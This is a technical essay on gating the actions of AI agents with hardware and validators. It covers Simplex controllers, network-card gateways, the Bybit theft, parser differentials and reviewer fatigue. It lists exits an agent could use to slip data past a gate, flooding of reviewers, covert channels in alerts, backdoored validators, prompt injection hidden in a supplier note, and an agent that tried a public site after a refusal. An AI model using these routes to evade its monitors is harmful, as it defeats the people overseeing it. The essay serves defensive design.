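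In approval terms, the decision module is both the validator and the enforcement point. It doesn't need a signed message for each command because it makes a new decision in every interval, but this means it has to run in every interval. Early versions ran all three parts as software on one computer, where an operating system fault could stop the safety controller along with everything else.

Bak, Chivukula and colleagues moved the safety controller and the decision module to separate hardware in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009). They tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised cart has to keep upright, and it tolerated the faults they deliberately caused in the control software and the operating system. They also applied the design to a pacemaker and compared its safety guarantees with those of an older model.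 Bak's industrial case study, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), used model checking, which explores a system's possible states, to help verify the decision logic before generating the hardware code.

Those tests covered accidental faults. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) extended the design to defend against attackers who control the main computer. The complex controller ran on a Linux PC, and a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA) held the decision module and the safety controller. The pendulum's sensors and motor were connected to the chip, so every command from the PC had to pass through it.

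The team took over the PC's controller and sent the motor the voltage that would topple the rod fastest. The chip monitored only the pendulum and detected the attack after five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds. The team then added a check on the controller's running time, which was normally 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds per cycle. The chip switched to the safety controller if the running time exceeded 5.7 microseconds, so it could detect added code about 17,500 times sooner.

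The timing check would probably not work for an AI agent. Mohan and colleagues tested the check on a short program running on an isolated processor core with interrupts switched off, and their "malicious code" was a loop of extra arithmetic. An AI model's running time varies far more than that program's. An attacker might also imitate the timing messages, which came from the PC. The check on the pendulum's state has neither weakness, because it doesn't depend on how the PC computes its commands.

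A decision module depends on its designer knowing which states are dangerous. Mohan and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged industrial motors by driving them at 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, when the normal range was 807 to 1,210. A module with that range in its rules would have blocked all three commands, but one that monitored only temperature would have passed them on.

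Simplex designs already protect some machines. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, whose safety controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to prevent an aircraft from hitting the ground. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies Simplex to systems that use deep learning. The approach suits a robot controlled by an AI agent if engineers can define a safe action in advance. A bank payment has no equivalent manoeuvre, so the gate has to refuse the payment or wait.

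### Ways around the card

As Nvidia says, DOCA Flow can enforce rules on encrypted traffic, but its basic firewall checks addresses, ports and connections, which are visible without decryption. So if the company allows encrypted connections to a file-sharing service, the agent can upload anything to it. The gateway on the card prevents this only if the card blocks every encrypted connection that the host opens for itself.

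Even a network card that works perfectly fails as a gate if traffic can bypass it. According to WWT, a technology reseller, each computing tray in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has one BlueField-4 and four other network cards, so a check on the BlueField alone would leave the other four unchecked. In July 2026 Nvidia described a feature called ASTRA, which makes the BlueField the control point for those cards as well.

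| Exit | Why the gate misses it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Another network card | It has its own cable | Remove it or put it under the gate's control |
| Management controller | It often has its own network port | Put a firewall between it and the host, as AWS does |
| Direct accelerator links | Data reaches another machine without using the network card | Gate every machine that the links connect |
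| Serial console | It sends text to administrators through a separate channel | Disable it or route it through the gate |

Slow exits matter too. A serial console at the common speed of 115,200 bits a second would take about two days to send the 2 GB file, but only about 3 milliseconds to send a 32-byte key. To look for forgotten exits, engineers can set the card to block everything and then try to send a marked file out through every other port.

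The card's own software is another weak point, because Ubuntu has far too much code to meet Anderson's third requirement, complete analysis. *SkimROOT* notes that the host can log in to a BlueField-3 over SSH, a standard remote-login system, so SSH should be switched off on a card used as a gate. A break-in on the card would be especially serious if the card also ran Argus, because the attacker could then use Argus's access to the host's memory. Moving the keys and the final approval check to a secure microcontroller on the card would leave much less code to trust, but the outgoing data would still need a path that only this chip can open.

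Finally, the host may reflash the card or return it to NIC mode despite the restrictions. The company can prepare for this by adding a check outside the machine. The gateway adds an authentication code to everything it sends, using a key that exists only on the card's Arm side, and the next network switch or router drops any traffic without a valid code. If an attacker puts the card into NIC mode, the gateway doesn't start, and the file gets no further than that switch or router.

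## How a well-protected approval can still be wrong

When every protection described so far works, the agent can't write to the latch, the validator's keys stay secret, and nothing leaves the machine except through the card. The card will still carry out exactly what the validator approved, including the validator's mistakes. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from a company even though its signing devices had worked as designed.

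### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold wallet" whose signing keys stay offline. Withdrawals required at least three signatures. Each signer had a hardware wallet, a small device that holds a private key and signs when its owner confirms. The signers acted as validators, and the enforcement point was a program on the Ethereum network that released ether only if the signatures were valid.

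The signers prepared and reviewed transfers on a website run by another company, Safe. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), attackers broke into a Safe developer's laptop on February 4, took over the developer's logged-in cloud sessions, and altered a script on the website on February 19. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that the altered script acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, probably the attackers' own.

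On February 21, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstruct the attack in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*:

1. The script saved a copy of the real transfer.
2. It sent a different transaction to the signer's device.
3. The signer confirmed, and the device signed the substitute.
4. The script put the original details back, so the next signer's screen presumably showed the ordinary transfer too.

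The substitute transaction called a function named "transfer", with an amount of zero, in a program the attackers had written, and let that program run as if it were part of Bybit's wallet. The function moved no money, but it overwrote the stored address of the wallet's own code. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' code, and they took 401,347 ether and other assets.

Two minutes after the transaction, the attackers restored the original script. About half an hour after Zhou approved the transfer, his finance chief called to tell him that all the ether was gone, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

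The Bybit attackers did not need to steal a signing key. Rivas and colleagues explain that some hardware wallets could have displayed the transaction's fields, but mostly as long strings of hexadecimal digits. The most important change was to an operation code, from 0 to 1, but Bybit had approved a genuine transaction with a 1 in January. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says the signers did not check the full details on their devices. Requiring three signatures added little protection because all three signers relied on the same website.

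### Showing the real action

A physical button gives no protection against a false description from the host, so the protected side must itself decode and display the action. Before a person approves a 2 GB transfer, for example, the trusted device should work out the file name, size and destination from the same data it signs.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. When the models saw only the agent's description, they refused 30% of harmful requests. When they saw a card generated from the actual request, they refused 98%. One request was to email a report to the user's boss and secretly copy in an outsider. All 15 models approved it when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card.

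With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests. Most of those refusals were caused by a flaw in the test, which left placeholder text in the messages, and without them the rate would be 2%. A separate phone did no better than a trusted display on the agent's own machine, but the experiments never let the attacker control that display. A separate device is necessary when the attacker controls the machine.

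In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the approval prompt for web-browsing agents from the pending action and displayed it outside the web page. Attacks that had succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, never succeeded with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks.

Decoding takes the most work, because the device must be able to interpret every type of action. In May 2026 an Ethereum working group launched a public registry of descriptions that wallets can use to display transactions in plain words. Bruikman (2026) explains in *Clear Signing* that independent reviewers vouch for the descriptions and each wallet chooses whom to trust. Four Pillars points out that coverage is voluntary and that the standard does not guarantee safety.

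Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends recomputing the transaction's hash on a separate secure computer and comparing it byte by byte with the one on the signing device. This needs no registry, but few people will carefully compare 64 hexadecimal digits many times a day.

Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can only make transfers, so that a device can describe everything it signs. This design is probably the best model for an approval gate. The company gives up some flexibility, because the gate must refuse any action it cannot fully describe on its display.

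### One request, two readings

Even without a false display, two programs can read the same request differently. Agents often write requests in JSON, a text format made of named fields, and nothing in the format stops a request from naming a field twice:

```
{"server": "203.0.113.12", "server": "198.51.100.7"}
```

If a request to send a file names two servers, the validator's software may keep the first and the card's software the last. The validator then approves one server, and the card sends the file to the other. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) gave the same inputs to 17 configurations of software that reads or checks such requests, and most pairs of configurations disagreed on some of the inputs.

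Signed messages have the same problem. GitHub Security Lab's *Sign in as anyone* describes a login library that used two different XML readers while checking one signature, so an attacker with one valid signed login message could impersonate another user.

The approval's digest should cover the decoded values, because both programs would get the same hash from the request's text even if they decoded it differently. The validator computes the digest from the address it read, and the card computes it from the address it is about to use. If the addresses differ, the request is refused. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend decoding each request once, keeping only the fields in the approved format and passing on the result. This stopped all 7,412 of their crafted inputs. However, every later component has to accept the decoded form, so a company may have to modify tools it already uses.

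### Facts the validator can check for itself

A validator can also read a request correctly and still decide on false information, because much of what it knows comes from the agent.

| Fact about the transfer | Can the validator get it independently? |
|---|---|
| The file's contents and size | Yes, by reading the copy the card will send |
| The destination address | Yes, because the card enforces it |
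| Who owns that address | Usually, from a list the agent can't edit |
| How much the agent has sent today | Yes, from its own records |
| Whether an employee asked for the transfer | Only if the employee's request reaches it directly |
| Which data the file came from | Only from a record outside the agent's control |
| What an encrypted file contains | Not without the key |
| Why the agent wants to send it | No |

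*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that checks evidence for each protected field of an action, using a trusted snapshot of the system the action will affect. Signatures can supply some of that evidence. In *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), the model provider signs each request the model makes, which shows that nobody altered it on the way. This adds a median of about 3 milliseconds. But a signed statement can still be false. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) found that signing stopped tampering between agents, but errors in extracting the original requirement limited what either signing or checking could achieve.

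Another approach is to withhold the agent's claims from the validator. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the review, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer. But the reviewer also lacks useful information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

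The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

### Harm in permitted steps

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note trick the agent into filling the report with individual invoice lines instead. The auditor is an approved recipient, so a check of only the agent's request to send the report finds nothing wrong.

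The proposed remedy is a trusted recorder that tracks which files each new file came from. It treats every output as if it may contain anything from its inputs. A gate using these records reduced forbidden actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks, and each check took about 24 milliseconds. When some events were missing from the record, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

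Hossain and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the recorder, so if the attacker controls the host, the recorder has to run outside it. A storage controller could run the recorder, but it can detect only reads and writes, not what a program does with the data in between. Once the agent had opened one confidential file, the controller would have to treat everything the agent wrote afterwards as confidential. Restarting the agent with empty memory for each task would limit this, but the agent would lose useful context.

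An agent can also split one large transfer into many small ones. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway totals recent actions and requires a new approval after five actions or $200 in ten minutes. An agent that acts slowly enough can stay below any such limit, and lowering the limit interrupts more ordinary work.

Some actions do more than their description suggests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The approval can include a hash of the script, and the gate can require separate approvals for anything the script tries to send or delete. Together, these measures stop the script from doing more than was approved, but they give the approver more decisions to make.

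### Too many decisions for people

Suppose a company's agents attempt 20,000 gated actions a day and the validator sends 1% of them to a person. At two minutes each, those 200 decisions take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is nearly a full working day for one employee.

People may become less careful as they review more permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

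Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Still, these caveats don't easily explain the decline within a session. If four of the 200 daily requests were dangerous, a reviewer who caught 5% would stop about one every five days.

More time and better evidence help people reject harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge agents' requests. With an ordinary prompt, the median decision took 16 seconds and people approved 55% of the harmful requests. When people saw a summary of the action's consequences and the events that led to it, the median rose to 33 seconds and the approval rate for harmful requests fell to 24%. Half of the requests were harmful, which probably made the volunteers more alert than they would be at work.

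An automated filter can reduce the number of decisions, but it misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic's fast first check flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would be 1,700 a day at this company and take 57 hours to review. A slower second check reduces the false alarms to 0.4%, or 80 a day, but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

People also seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A person could therefore approve a plan, and the validator could check each action against it. A plan is less exact than a digest, so the validator would have to determine whether the plan covers each action.

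An agent could also flood the reviewer with requests. Kodathala and colleagues tested this on a simulated human approver. Flooding always worked when there were no limits, and it still worked 45% to 60% of the time under limits that included a cap of six requests a minute and a lockout after three refusals. The lockout can also block an honest agent.

### When the validator stops working

If the validator crashes, the card receives no approvals and sends nothing. At 20,000 actions a day, a one-hour outage delays about 830 actions. These may include backups, security updates and the alert that engineers would receive about the crash.

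A second validator makes outages rarer. A single validator that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If two such validators fail independently, both are down at once for only about 32 seconds a year. But two copies of the same software are likely to crash on the same input. And if either validator can approve an action, an attacker needs to fool only the weaker one.

If stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight, the machine needs a fallback such as a Simplex safety controller. For less critical systems, the card can hold a short list of actions that never need approval, such as an alert to the engineer on duty. The alert should be a fixed message, because an agent that could write 200 bytes of its own text into an alert every minute could send out 288 KB a day, enough for thousands of secret keys.

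A refusal can also lead an agent to try something worse. After an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the reviewer blocked it. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests and then watched the agent try another approach, without knowing whether it still respected the limit. In auto mode as first released, Claude Code handed control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and shut down if nobody was available. This limits repeated attempts, but a few false alarms can end a long job.

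Many companies will want an emergency override. An attacker who controls the host can exploit this by stopping the validator and waiting for staff to switch the gate off. Overrides can also become a habit. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off, though mostly for convenience and not because of an emergency.

A safer override leaves the gate on and gives special approval for one exact action. The approval expires quickly and needs signatures from two people on their own devices, and the card keeps a permanent count of its uses. The company therefore needs two people on call at all hours, and they should practise using the override.

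### Who can change the validator

Anyone who can update the validator can change its decisions without attacking a latch or a key. At Safe, access to one developer's accounts was enough to change what Bybit's signers saw. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, had a similar incident about two years earlier. Attackers tricked a former employee, gained access to the system that distributes Ledger's software, and stole roughly $600,000 from users, as Blockworks' *Bybit attack shows ‘fundamental’ need for institutional-grade security* reports.

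Splitting the update key makes this harder. Suppose five people hold shares of the key and any three can sign an update. If a thief has a 2% chance of getting each share in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance of the thief getting at least three that year is about 1 in 13,000. That independence can easily fail, as it did with Bybit's signers. Each holder should therefore build the update from its source code on a separate machine and compare the hash before signing, although this slows down every update.

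A public log of releases exposes secret updates. Anyone can read the log, its operator can only add to it, and the card accepts a validator only with proof that the log contains the validator's hash. If the log is a tree of hashes, the proof for one release among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Safe's attackers targeted one customer and removed their script within minutes of the theft, but a log entry would have remained.

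The log does not stop a bad release, so the card could wait 24 hours after each new entry to give people time to object. This would also delay urgent security fixes, and an exception for emergencies would need the same safeguards as any other override.

These protections don't stop three key holders who work together, or one trusted programmer whose harmful change looks innocent to the others. The problem is harder with an AI validator, because nobody can read billions of numerical weights and find a hidden rule. The company can run the old and new versions on last month's 600,000 requests and examine every decision that changed. At two seconds per request, running the new version takes about 14 days on one machine or 3.3 hours on 100. The comparison would catch a broad change in behaviour, but not a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

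The validator's rules and prompts need the same protection as its code. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, lets customers define which systems it trusts and which actions it blocks. If the people who run the agents can edit such settings without a second person's approval, they can add an outside server to the trusted list.
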